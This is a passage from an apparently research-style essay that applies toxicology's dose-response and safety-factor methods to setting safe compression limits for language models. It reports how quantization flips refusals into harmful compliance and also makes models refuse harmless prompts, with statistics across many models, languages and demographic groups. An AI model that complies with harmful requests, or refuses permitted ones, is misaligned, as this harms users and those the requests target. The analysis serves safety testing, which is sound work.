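The results differ greatly. Lagarde and colleagues rated 82 of 148 reported reversals as moderately to highly plausible. Only 10 of the 179 sets of animal data examined for EFSA passed all six checks, and most of the others probably failed because of a single outlying dose group. Claire Beausoleil worked on both projects, so the difference comes more from the criteria and the data than from a disagreement between opposing groups of researchers. For example, Lagarde's set included experiments on cells. Neither figure measures how common reversals are among chemicals in general, since both teams searched for studies that had already reported one.

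Statistical evidence alone is not enough, according to More, Benford and colleagues. The reversal also has to make biological sense, and the effect has to matter for health. But Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015) argue in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* that an effect may be harmful even if a study was too small to detect it. Strict criteria help assessors avoid false alarms, but they also make a real reversal easier to dismiss.

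### What assessors can do about one

The most direct way to handle such a curve is to test more low doses, as the DEHP researchers did. Another is to model only the part of the curve relevant to the limit, leaving out high doses at which other processes affect the response.

*Toxic Responses Induced at High Doses May Affect Benchmark Doses* (Zarn, Zürcher and Geiser, 2020) shows why the second might be needed. It considers a hypothetical chemical that harms one group of animals at doses of 2 and above, and another group, by a different mechanism, at doses of 9 and above. It then calculates a BMDL for each of 341 made-up studies of the chemical, each with a control group and three doses. The lowest dose is always 1, which is harmless, so the NOAEL is always 1. The BMDLs range from 0.04 to 18, and about 60% are at or above 2, where the chemical is already harmful.

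In one design, groups of 50 animals received doses of 0, 1, 5 and 25, and the numbers that fell ill were 0, 0, 5 and 5. The BMDL was 9.3, well above the dose of 5 that made a tenth of the animals ill. When 10 animals instead of 5 fell ill at the top dose, with the same results at the lower doses, the BMDL dropped to 5.6.

Zarn and colleagues conclude that the NOAEL is at least as suitable when the mechanisms are unknown. Their set-up favours it, though, because every study happened to include a dose just below the point where harm began, and the true curves were steps, which smooth curves fit badly. The warning about the top dose still applies to compression. A 2-bit cache can destroy a model's ability to produce language, so results at 2 bits may be a poor guide to how refusal changes at 4 bits.

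The assessor can also change what is measured, in one of two ways. The first is to split the response into the separate processes behind it. More, Benford and colleagues cite work by Conolly and Lutz, who explained four kinds of reversal as the sum of simpler responses that each run in one direction. The second is to treat a rise and a fall as separate harms. Nutritionists already do this. Too little of a vitamin causes deficiency and too much is toxic, so they set lower and upper limits for acceptable intake.

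### Is the rise in Llama-3.1-8B noise?

The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 320 HarmBench requests, with counts calculated from their percentages. The last column comes from 250 harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

| KV cache | Harmful requests refused | Refusal rate | New failures | New refusals | Harmless prompts refused |
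|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 209 | 65.3% | – | – | 7.6% |
| 8-bit | 206 | 64.4% | 5 | 2 | – |
| 4-bit | 208 | 65.0% | 11 | 10 | 7.2% |
| 3-bit | 245 | 76.6% | 25 | 61 | 30.4% |
| 2-bit | 111 | 34.7% | 151 | 53 | 85.2% |

The small dips at 8 and 4 bits could easily be due to chance. The rise at 3 bits is unlikely to be, since an exact McNemar test on the 86 flips gives p < 0.001. It would remain significant after correcting for all 44 combinations of model and bit count that Xu and colleagues tested on HarmBench. Refusal also rose on AdvBench, from 93.1% to 96.3%, with 8 new failures and 25 new refusals (p = 0.005).

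The EFSA checks are harder to pass. Llama fails the third, which asks about a single outlying group, because only one level rises. Lagarde's scoring system gives the rise 8.5 points, or "low to moderate": 3 for the three levels before the curve crosses back, 2 for one significant level, 3 for the repeat on AdvBench and 0.5 for a modest effect. A moderate rating requires more than 12. Yet the same decision tree would accept the rise on the statistical test alone, because it uses the score only for studies with poorly reported data.

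Mistral-Small-24B gives stronger evidence that refusal can rise before it falls. It refused 63.4% of the requests originally, 67.8% at 4 bits, 78.1% at 3 bits and 50.0% at 2 bits. Both rises are significant, so one odd result cannot explain the pattern. Yi-1.5-34B also rose at 3 bits, from 50.6% to 57.8%, before falling to 24.1%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, but only results between 3 and 4 bits would show whether Llama's refusal rate rises and falls smoothly or is unusually high at one setting.

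### Better safety or lost discrimination?

If compression had made these models safer, they would refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. They did not.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, 16-bit → 3-bit | Harmless prompts refused, 16-bit → 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% → 76.6% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% → 78.1% | 12.0% → 22.4% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 50.6% → 57.8% | 4.4% → 14.8% |
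| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% → 32.8% | 17.2% → 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.1% → 35.3% | 7.2% → 52.4% |

The last two rows show that all five models refused more harmless prompts at 3 bits, whether their refusal of harmful requests went up or down. Xu and colleagues interpret this as lost discrimination, meaning that the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, a model's refusal rate rises only because its errors happen to lean toward refusing.

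However, a model can also refuse more of everything because it has become more cautious, while still telling the two kinds of prompt apart as well as before. A standard measure of discrimination separates these possibilities:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Extra caution raises both terms equally and so doesn't change d′, which falls when the model gets worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

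XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts. The original Llama refused 95.0% of them, giving a d′ of 3.1. The 3-bit version answered 13 that the original had refused. Even if it refused all ten that the original had answered, it would refuse only 93.5%, and d′ would be 2.0. If compression had only made Llama more cautious, then at the observed rate of refusals on harmless prompts, it would have refused more than 99% of the harmful ones. Compression therefore also made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

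For Mistral-Small-24B, the same calculation gives 2.5 for the original model and between 2.0 and 2.8 for the 3-bit version. The model may have just become more cautious, so Xu and colleagues' explanation is not established for every model whose refusal rate rose.

Some of the new refusals could be gibberish that the classifier labelled as refusal, as could some of DeepSeek-7B's at 2 bits. Llama's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31 at 3 bits. Mistral-Small's rose only from 10.0 to 12.0, so gibberish is a less likely explanation there. At 2 bits, Llama seemed to refuse 85.2% of harmless prompts but at most 55.5% of harmful ones. A model that had only become more cautious would not refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, so the 2-bit labels probably reflect how the classifier labels nonsense as much as how the model responds to harmful prompts.

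### Gains in pruned and quantized weights

Compression of the weights can produce similar gains. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, described earlier, complied with fewer jailbreaks but also refused more harmless prompts.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) pruned Mistral-7B to make it safer, removing weights that were more active during unsafe answers than safe ones. Removing 3% of the weights in one pass cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 11.2%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.7% to 36.3% and a ten-point usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 2.70. Counting only unsafe answers would have shown an improvement in a model that was barely usable. A more careful search for weights to prune cut unsafe answers to 1.2% and kept usefulness at 7.13, but the model then refused 46.0% of harmless prompts. These results come from one level of pruning, chosen for safety, so they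 show the trade-off but not whether refusals would fall with more pruning.

Qwen3-8B is the best candidate for a real improvement. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 75.4% of 313 dangerous prompts at full precision, 76.0% at INT8 and 78.9% at INT4. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed flat, at 4.1%, 3.4% and 3.7%. But the gain at INT4 is only 11 prompts. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, chance would produce a difference that large about 30% of the time. A paired test might be more sensitive, but it requires knowing how many prompts changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way.

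Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove refusal. At INT4, its rate of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, and its internal signals separated dangerous from harmless prompts somewhat better. The researchers suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. This is a plausible way for compression to restore safety, but it applies to a model whose refusal had been removed, and the drop in harmful answers is again small enough to be chance.

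A 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, cited by Prosvirnin and colleagues, also found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. So far, the large gains have come with more refusals of harmless prompts, and the gains without those extra refusals have been too small to distinguish from noise.

### What a one-way curve hides

A tester might fit a log-logistic curve to the share of HarmBench requests that Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse: 34.7%, 35.6%, 35.0%, 23.4% and 65.3%. The curve cannot dip, so the best fit stays flat at about 32% through the first four levels and then rises almost vertically to 65% at 2 bits. With step size as the dose, the benchmark dose for 10% extra risk is just above 2 bits and the BMDL is about 2.5 bits. A developer who rounded up to a whole number of bits would approve the 3-bit build.

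EPA's test of fit would reject the curve here, with p below 0.002. If the same percentages came from 80 requests instead of 320, p would be at least 0.15 and the curve would pass. An assessor might respond to the bad fit by dropping the highest dose, as EPA allows when no curve fits. Here that would remove the only dose with a net loss of refusals, leaving no harm to model.

New failures rose at every step, from 5 to 11, 25 and 151. New refusals rose from 2 to 10 and 61, then fell slightly to 53. Refusal peaked at 3 bits because new refusals outnumbered new failures only at that step, as Conolly and Lutz's account of reversals would suggest. The net rate doesn't show the 3-bit build's 25 new failures because its new refusals more than offset them.

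### A limit on both sides

Ordinary benchmark dose methods work again once the tester separates the two processes. The table uses a benchmark response of 10% for each measure and a background of zero for new failures.

| Response | Extra risk at 4 bits | Extra risk at 3 bits | BMD | Whole-number limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss of refusals | 0.5% | −17.2% | Just above 2 bits | 3 bits |
| New failures | 5.3% | 12.0% | 3.2 bits | 4 bits |
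| Refusals of harmless prompts | −0.4% | 24.7% | 3.4 bits | 4 bits |

The BMD for new failures comes from interpolation between 4 and 3 bits. The BMD for harmless prompts comes from a log-logistic curve, which gives a BMDL of about 3.6 bits. The 4-bit build passes the test for new failures with some margin, since it had only 11 in 209, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above 9%.

The analogy with vitamins holds only in part. People need some minimum amount of a vitamin, so its acceptable range has both a floor and a ceiling. Compression has no required minimum, so its range has no floor. Too little refusal and too much refusal are both bad behaviour in a model. Each gives its own ceiling on compression, and the stricter one applies.

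The two benchmark responses can differ. A developer who considers a needless refusal less serious than a harmful answer might accept 30% extra risk on harmless prompts. Llama's 3-bit build would then meet that limit, but its new failures would still rule it out.

Testing harmless prompts as well as harmful ones adds little work, because sets like XSTest are already public. A tester who cannot run the harmless prompts on every build should at least run them on any build whose refusal rate has risen, because Llama's apparent improvement came one bit of precision before its refusal rate collapsed.

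## Does an average limit protect the most fragile cases?

The limits calculated so far are based on an average across a list of harmful requests, and an average can hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose the original model refuses equally often in every language, a tenth of the requests are in Korean, and a build loses 30% of its Korean refusals but none of the others. The overall loss is then 3%, well within a limit of 10% extra risk.

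Toxicologists face this problem when they set limits for people. Breeders keep laboratory rats genetically similar, and every rat in a study eats the same food, so even a perfect rat study reveals little about how much people differ in sensitivity.

### The factor of ten for human differences

Toxicologists usually divide the reference point by 10 to protect people who are more sensitive than average. They often treat this factor as the product of two smaller ones: a toxicokinetic factor for differences in how bodies absorb, break down and remove a chemical, and a toxicodynamic factor for differences in how strongly tissues react to the same internal concentration. Each is the square root of 10, about 3.16, which assessors often round to 3.

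The split lets assessors replace part of the default with data. If blood tests show that people who clear a chemical slowly reach twice the typical concentration, the toxicokinetic factor falls from 3.16 to 2, and the total from 10 to 6.3. If those people reached five times the typical concentration, the total would rise to 15.8.

Since 1996, US law has required the EPA to apply an extra safety factor of 10 for infants and children when it sets limits on pesticides in food, unless reliable data support a different factor. But children are not always more sensitive. In data Chiu presents on methacholine, an inhaled drug that narrows the airways, nine-year-olds in New Zealand had much the same range of sensitivity as military veterans and Norwegian adults. Smokers with mildly obstructed airways reacted at lower doses but differed less from one another than members of the other groups did. A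 factor based on the spread within a healthy group could therefore fail to protect a group that is more sensitive as a whole.

The number 10 is partly a convention, with no definition of who counts as sensitive or what share of chemicals it should be large enough for. Chiu uses a World Health Organization (WHO) reanalysis of human data to show how much these choices matter. The table gives the factor needed to get from a typical person's dose to a sensitive person's.

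| Who counts as sensitive | Factor for the median chemical | Factor that covers 95% of chemicals | Share of chemicals that a factor of 10 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive 5% of people | 3.4 | 14 | About 90% |
| Most sensitive 1% of people | 5.7 | 42 | About 70% |

A safety factor of 10 is more than enough for most chemicals, but too small for about three in ten if the aim is to protect 99% of people.

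### A dose for a stated share of people

In 2014 the WHO's International Programme on Chemical Safety (WHO/IPCS) published a method that makes these choices explicit. It estimates the target human dose (HD), at which a share I of the population has an effect of size M or larger:

HD = BMD × DAF / (UF_A × UF_H)

BMD is the animal dose that causes an effect of size M, and DAF adjusts for body size. UF_A covers the remaining differences between animals and people, and UF_H covers differences among people. If people's sensitivities follow a lognormal distribution, UF_H is the geometric standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) raised to the power |z|, where z is the point on a standard normal curve with a share I of the population below it. For the most sensitive 1%, |z| is 2.33, so a geometric standard deviation of 2.11 gives a factor of 5.7.

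The method treats uncertain quantities as ranges. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rat study finds that 20 mg per kg a day makes livers 10% heavier, and that the lower confidence limit on that dose (the BMDL) is 10 mg per kg a day. Each cautious value has a 5% chance of not being cautious enough.

| Quantity | Middle value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| BMD (mg per kg a day) | 20 | 10 |
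| Divide by, for body size | 4 | 4 |
| Divide by, for other differences between rats and people | 1 | 3 |
| Divide by, for the most sensitive 1% of people | 5.7 | 42 |

The middle values give 20 / (4 × 1 × 5.7), or about 0.9 mg per kg a day. Using the cautious value for every quantity gives 0.02, but it is very unlikely that all of them are needed at once. A computer can draw each quantity at random from its range many times and take the 5th percentile of the results, which here is about 0.08. An assessor could then be 95% confident that a dose of 0.08 mg per kg a day would increase liver weight by 10% or more in at most 1% of people. The traditional calculation gives a similar limit of 10/100, or 0.1, but without a stated level of confidence or share of people affected.

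Chiu reports a similar pattern for 1,522 combinations of chemical and effect. With I set at 1%, most of the probabilistic limits were within a factor of ten of the traditional ones. But the uncertainty about each target dose typically spanned a factor of about 50 when the reference point was a BMDL from a long study, and about 400 when it was a LOAEL from a shorter one. Human variability was one of the two largest sources of uncertainty.

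### Prompts that a model only just refuses

In compression, the closest counterpart to a sensitive person is a prompt that the original model only just refuses. The noise formula from *The Vulnerability Window*, the study of quantized reward models described earlier, applies to such cases. A decision with margin m flips when quantization noise of typical size σ pushes the margin past zero:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

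As noted earlier, 88.9% to 100% of the flips in that study had margins below 2σ.

Under the formula, cases with different margins break at different levels of compression, and these breaking points vary like the individual tolerances behind a dose-response curve. Suppose σ is 1 at 5 bits and doubles with each bit removed.

| Original margin | Chance of a flip at 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
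|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 4 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 2% | 16% |
| 16 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A prompt with a quarter of another's margin reaches the same chance of flipping at a precision two bits higher. On this scale, a safety factor of 10 would add about 3.3 bits, so a limit of 4 bits would become 8 after rounding up. But nobody has shown that 10 is the right factor for prompts.

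Other studies also find that flips are concentrated where the original model had low confidence. For the smaller of the two models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) fitted the same bell-shaped noise to two language models that produce several words at once. The fitted curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other.

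Different quantization methods also tend to produce large errors on the same inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on samples of web text. If this also holds for refusals, a tester could make one list of fragile prompts and use it to test many builds.

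A tester could find such prompts by sending each request to the original model 20 times with some randomness and noting which ones it sometimes answers. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) supports this approach for models that operate software tools. Quantization mostly increased errors that the original model already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

The formula is less reliable for predicting how many decisions will flip. It predicted too many flips for all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method. It greatly underestimated the flips for one judge model because some decisions flipped despite margins of 3σ to 5σ. Counting flips on 200 sample problems predicted flips on similar problems better, with an average error of 1.0 points compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula did better on different kinds of problems.

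Noise with a mean of zero also cannot explain a collapse. If it acts independently on each prompt, it can flip at most about half of a model's refusals, but Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% with a 2-bit KV cache. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a single layer controls refusal, prompts have similar margins and fail at nearly the same level of compression. They offer this as an intuition, not a formal result. It explains why a collapse is sudden, but not why so many refusals disappear.

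### Do margins shrink or shift?

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a rival account in 2026. As Khan and Tiwari (2026) describe it in *Sirius-Tiamat*, quantization shrinks decision margins roughly in proportion to their size. Shrinkage alone never flips a decision, because a positive margin stays positive, but it makes every decision easier for noise to flip. If a margin of 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, shrinks by 40% to 1.2σ, the chance of a flip rises from 2% to 12%.

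There is some evidence that quantization shrinks margins. *HiFA4* (2026) quantized part of a model's calculations to 4 bits and looked only at questions that every version answered correctly, and the gap between the top two options still narrowed noticeably. In the smallest reward model in *The Vulnerability Window*, simple 4-bit rounding shrank margins by about 41%. Yet adding shrinkage and a constant shift to the noise formula improved its predictions of new flips in only 17 of the 30 combinations, about what chance would give.

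Khan and Tiwari tested the idea on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between listed options, and found that margins moved by a constant amount instead of shrinking. A constant shift matters more for a compression limit than shrinkage because it pushes all decisions with small margins the same way. If every refusal margin fell by 1, the model would answer every request it had previously refused with a margin below 1, and no new refusals would offset this. Kaya's finding that reversing the rounding error tends to reverse the change in refusal also fits a shift better than pure noise.

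Models may behave differently, so a tester should not base a limit on any one of these accounts. They all imply that decisions with narrow margins fail first, so the tester can still decide which prompts to test most heavily. In Laya, the original margin alone ranked a flipped decision as more fragile than an unflipped one 91% of the time under 4-bit rounding.

### Languages other than English

Safety training relies heavily on English, so refusals in other languages may have narrower margins. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* tested three models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts available in several languages. The table uses its results for two 4-bit methods to show what share of the original model's safe responses each compressed build lost. This share is the extra risk if every response that is not safe counts as harm.

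| Build | English | Korean | Arabic | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | −0.6% | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | −0.8% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 5.5% | 54.9% | 51.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 3.2% | 36.8% | 22.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 0.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | −0.7% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

With a benchmark response of 10%, all six builds would pass a test in English, four would pass on the combined results, and only one would pass in every language. An average limit would therefore accept both Gemma builds and the Qwen GPTQ build, even though each fails in one language.

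Several of these figures are close to 10%, so a new set of prompts could change which builds pass. Some of the lost safe responses may have been replaced by irrelevant answers rather than unsafe ones, since the researchers counted irrelevant answers separately. Llama's GPTQ build may be a bad conversion, because its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 77% to 35%. Still, English had the smallest loss for every build.

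A compression limit also cannot give users of a language more protection than the original model did. The uncompressed Llama responded safely to only 15% of the Korean prompts. As a remedy, the researchers kept the 60% of weights that matter most for fairness and safety at 16 bits and quantized the rest. This raised Llama's safe responses to 66% in Korean and 89% in Arabic, but the resulting model averages about 11 bits per weight and saves much less memory than quantizing every weight. Gains that large may also come with more refusals of harmless requests.

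### Medical and other specialist uses

A model that keeps its general refusals can still lose refusals in a specialist field. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-7B lost almost none of its safe responses to MultiJail's English prompts, but the 4-bit GPTQ build of the same model in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* lost 17.8% of its medical refusals. The two teams made their builds separately and scored the answers differently, so the medical subject matter may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a developer of a medical application could not safely rely on the general result.

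Specialist training does not necessarily protect a model from the effects of compression. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B, which had extra training on medical papers, lost 19.7% of its score on a medical knowledge test, far more than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals by another medical model, Meditron-7B, fell by 28.3%, but only from about 46 of 450 requests to 33.

More generally, a model's decisions seem to be fragile on unfamiliar material. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits, 4.3% of its decisions changed on the kinds of question it had trained on, compared with 21.4% on public test questions of other kinds. Laya was close to guessing on the public questions, so many of those changes did not make its answers worse, and the result is stronger evidence of instability than of harm.

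### Demographic groups behind a steady average

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized builds on 13 tests of social bias. On one test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Responses the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more responses switched, which suggests that uncertainty helps cause the switching.

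The changes differed between groups. In questions about men and about short people, the share of biased responses moved as follows.

| Results included | Short people | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All models and builds | −1.1 points | +1.6 points |
| Five builds of Qwen2.5-14B | −10.3 | +7.0 |
| Most extreme single build | −14.1 | +18.6 |

The middle row is better evidence than the last row because it shows a gap of about 17 points between two groups, averaged over several builds of the same model. The two figures in the last row come from different models, so the difference of almost 33 points between them is not a gap within one model. They are also the extremes of a large set of results, where chance alone makes some results look extreme.

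An average hides less when every group gets worse by a similar amount. Rath and Maliakkal reported results for five kinds of stereotype after pruning half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda. Stereotyped answers rose from 44.6% to 61.7% for age and from 28.4% to 58.5% for social class, with race, religion and gender identity in between. The extra risk was 30% to 42% in every category, so this build would have failed a limit on the average. Average limits are least reliable when some groups improve while others get worse, or when only a small group is affected.

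### What separate limits would cost

A developer can set a separate limit for each language, topic or group of people, so a build might pass for English but not for Arabic. These subgroup limits suit a company that controls how customers use its model. Once a build is free to download, anyone can use it in any language, so it is safer to use a worst-group limit, which a build meets only if it passes for every group.

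Testing each group separately takes many prompts. Suppose a build's true net loss in each group is 5% of refusals, with 8% flipping to compliance and 3% flipping back, and the developer wants to show that the loss is below 10%. For an 80% chance of passing with one group, using a one-sided 95% limit, the test needs about 270 prompts that the original model refused. With 20 groups of that size, the chance that all of them pass is only about 1%, even though the true loss in each is below 10%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 670 refused prompts per group, or more than 13,000 in total.

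The developer does not need to correct for testing 20 groups, because a build with one bad group can pass only if that group passes its own test. But the observed loss in the worst group is a poor estimate of its true loss. If all 20 groups had a true loss of 5% and the tester used 100 refused prompts for each, the worst group would typically appear to have lost about 11%. The tester should therefore retest that group on new prompts before concluding that it is especially fragile.

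Prompt groups that the original model seldom refuses need the longest lists of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 15% of MultiJail's Korean prompts, so collecting 270 safe responses would take nearly 1,800 prompts. Stricter limits would also require more prompts, because ruling out a 1% rate of harm would take several hundred harm-free results from each group.

Testers can save some of this effort by running every prompt on which the original model has a narrow margin but only a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full list. They should not skip the high-confidence prompts altogether. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's larger model, the NVFP4 build changed 28 of the 19,233 answers that the original had given with at least 90% confidence. Such changes were rare, but a single one could mean that the compressed model no longer refuses a request about a weapon.

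No list will include every group, but the WHO/IPCS method offers a useful way to state the goal, such as a bit count at which no more than 5% of languages lose more than 10% of their refusals. To estimate that bit count, a tester would measure how much the loss varies between languages and set the limit for a fragile language instead of an average one. Three languages are far too few to measure that variation. MultiJail covers ten, but a tester would also need languages that represent the ones people will use, including those in which the original model is weakest.

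## Can a limit found on one model be used for another?

Each limit calculated so far applies only to the model tested. Developers release new models often, so they may want to reuse a limit found on an older one. Toxicologists similarly use studies of rats to set limits for people, and ecologists use tests on a few dozen species to set limits that protect a whole river.

### From rats to people

Toxicologists often begin by adjusting the dose for body size, because small animals usually clear a chemical faster for their weight than large ones do. A common rule, with both doses in mg per kg of body weight, is:

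human dose = animal dose × (animal weight / human weight)^(1/4)

For a 0.25 kg rat and a 70 kg person, the multiplier is 0.24, or about one quarter. It reduces the BMDL in the earlier worked example from 12.9 to 3.2 mg per kg a day. Dividing by 3 for species differences that body size does not explain gives 1.1, and dividing by 10 for differences among people gives a limit of 0.11 mg per kg a day. The older method skips the scaling and divides 12.9 by 10 for species differences and by 10 again for differences among people, which gives 0.13.

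Both methods assume that people suffer the same harm as rats, only at a different dose. Toxicologists can replace parts of the calculation with data when they have them. The National Academies describe models that track a chemical through an animal's tissues. To make predictions for people, toxicologists substitute human tissue volumes and blood flows. Sometimes the mechanism shows that an effect does not occur in people. For example, EPA disregards certain kidney tumours in male rats because the tumours depend on a protein that people do not make.

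### The margin of exposure

When the data cannot support a fixed limit, toxicologists may instead report a margin of exposure, the reference point divided by the dose people actually receive. *Ethyl carbamate in Swedish and American smokeless tobacco products* gives the figures for a carcinogen found in some foods and alcoholic drinks. The reference point is its BMDL of 0.3 mg per kg a day, or 18,000 micrograms a day for a 60 kg person. A diet without alcohol supplies at most about 1 microgram a day, so the margin is at least about 18,000.

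For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*, explain that this number is a factor of 100 for differences between species and among people, multiplied by another 100 for uncertainty about how the cancer develops and what happens below the BMDL. They stress that the margin does not measure risk, although it helps officials decide what to deal with first. The threshold also depends on the harm. According to *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, EU countries normally look for a combined margin of 100 for pesticides, but they also checked for 500 for malformations of the skull and face because these are so severe.

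For a compressed model, the size of the rounding step can take the place of exposure. DeepSeek-7B's BMDL of 4.0 bits corresponds to a step of 1/15 of the range. An 8-bit KV cache has a step of 1/255, so its margin, the ratio of the two steps, is 17. A 6-bit cache has a margin of 4.2. A margin of 100 would require 10.6 bits, so the thresholds used for chemicals would rule out nearly all useful compression. The margin could still help if developers published the reference point, because anyone who made a new build with the same method could then calculate its margin and see how urgently it needed testing.

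### Protecting 95% of species

Ecologists have to protect thousands of species, most of which nobody has tested. They use a species sensitivity distribution, a curve fitted to the concentrations that harm the tested species. *Use of the Species Sensitivity Distribution Approach to Derive Ecological Threshold* explains the usual target, the HC5, which is the concentration hazardous to 5% of species.

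Moore, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for Phylogenetic Autocorrelation in Species Sensitivity Distributions*, give an example for the insecticide chlorpyrifos and 73 aquatic species. For each species, they used the concentration that affects half of the individuals. The middle of the fitted distribution was 8.03 micrograms per litre, and the natural logarithms of the concentrations had a standard deviation of 3.10. On a normal curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so:

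HC5 = exp(ln 8.03 − 1.645 × 3.10) ≈ 0.049 micrograms per litre

Assessors then divide the HC5 by a factor of 1 to 5, depending on how uncertain the data are (*Coupled In Silico Toxicology Models Reveal Equivalent Ecological Risks from BPA*). With a factor of 5, the limit for chlorpyrifos would be about 0.01 micrograms per litre.

The method assumes that the tested species are independent and representative of the rest, but tested species are often related, and related species tend to have similar sensitivities. Moore and colleagues estimated that their 73 species carried about as much information as 38 independent ones. Correcting for this barely changed the estimated HC5, which fell from 0.0491 to 0.0475, but the estimate is less certain than it would be with 73 independent species.

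Small samples are a bigger problem. Iwasaki and Yanagihara (2025), in *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions*, took 35 chemicals, each tested on more than 50 species. For each chemical, they repeatedly drew 15 species at random and compared the resulting HC5 with the value from the full set. With a lognormal curve, 95% of the estimates typically fell between 0.25 and 6 times the full-set value, and averaging five curves did not help much.

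For one chemical, aniline, the typical estimate was 4 to 8 times too high, which would make a limit based on it too lax. Water fleas are unusually sensitive to aniline, and the researchers think the estimate went wrong when a sample contained too few of them. A set of language models could similarly leave out an unusually fragile type.

### Where eleven models fail

Xu and colleagues provide the best data for building such a distribution for language models. In June 2026 they reported quantizing the KV caches of eleven models, with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and testing the models on 1,894 prompts. The prompts included the sets described earlier and 541 that test whether a model follows instructions.

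The table shows the highest tested bit count at which each model complied with at least 10% of the requests it had originally refused. AdvBench and HarmBench results cover 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First failure, AdvBench | First failure, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 6 bits* | 6 bits* |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7 | 3 | 4 |
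| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72 | 2 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 34 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24 | 2 | 2 |

Qwen-2.5-7B originally refused 48 of the 63 prompts in the set. It complied with 17 of those 48 at 6 bits and 3 at 8 bits.

On AdvBench, the models begin to fail at between 6 and 2 bits, a 21-fold range in the rounding step. Seven of the eleven models fail earlier on HarmBench, so even for one model, a limit may not carry over from one set of prompts to another. Mixtral's failure at 8 bits is the least certain, at exactly 12 of 120 refusals.

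Ordinary quality checks would catch some of these failures. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity jumped from 6.5 to 1,803, and the share of instruction-following prompts it passed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral-7B's failure at 4 bits is much harder to notice. It complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had originally refused, but its perplexity rose only 3%. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, because 44 new refusals almost offset the 50 new failures. If the table used the net loss of refusals, Mistral-7B and Mixtral would both first fail at 2 bits on AdvBench.

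Model size seems a natural counterpart to body weight, but it is a poor guide to how much compression models from different families can tolerate. In the three families with more than one member, the largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every word) tolerated more compression than the smallest. But Gemma-2-9B tolerated more than Mixtral, which has five times as many parameters, so no simple scaling rule fits.

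### A rough sensitivity distribution

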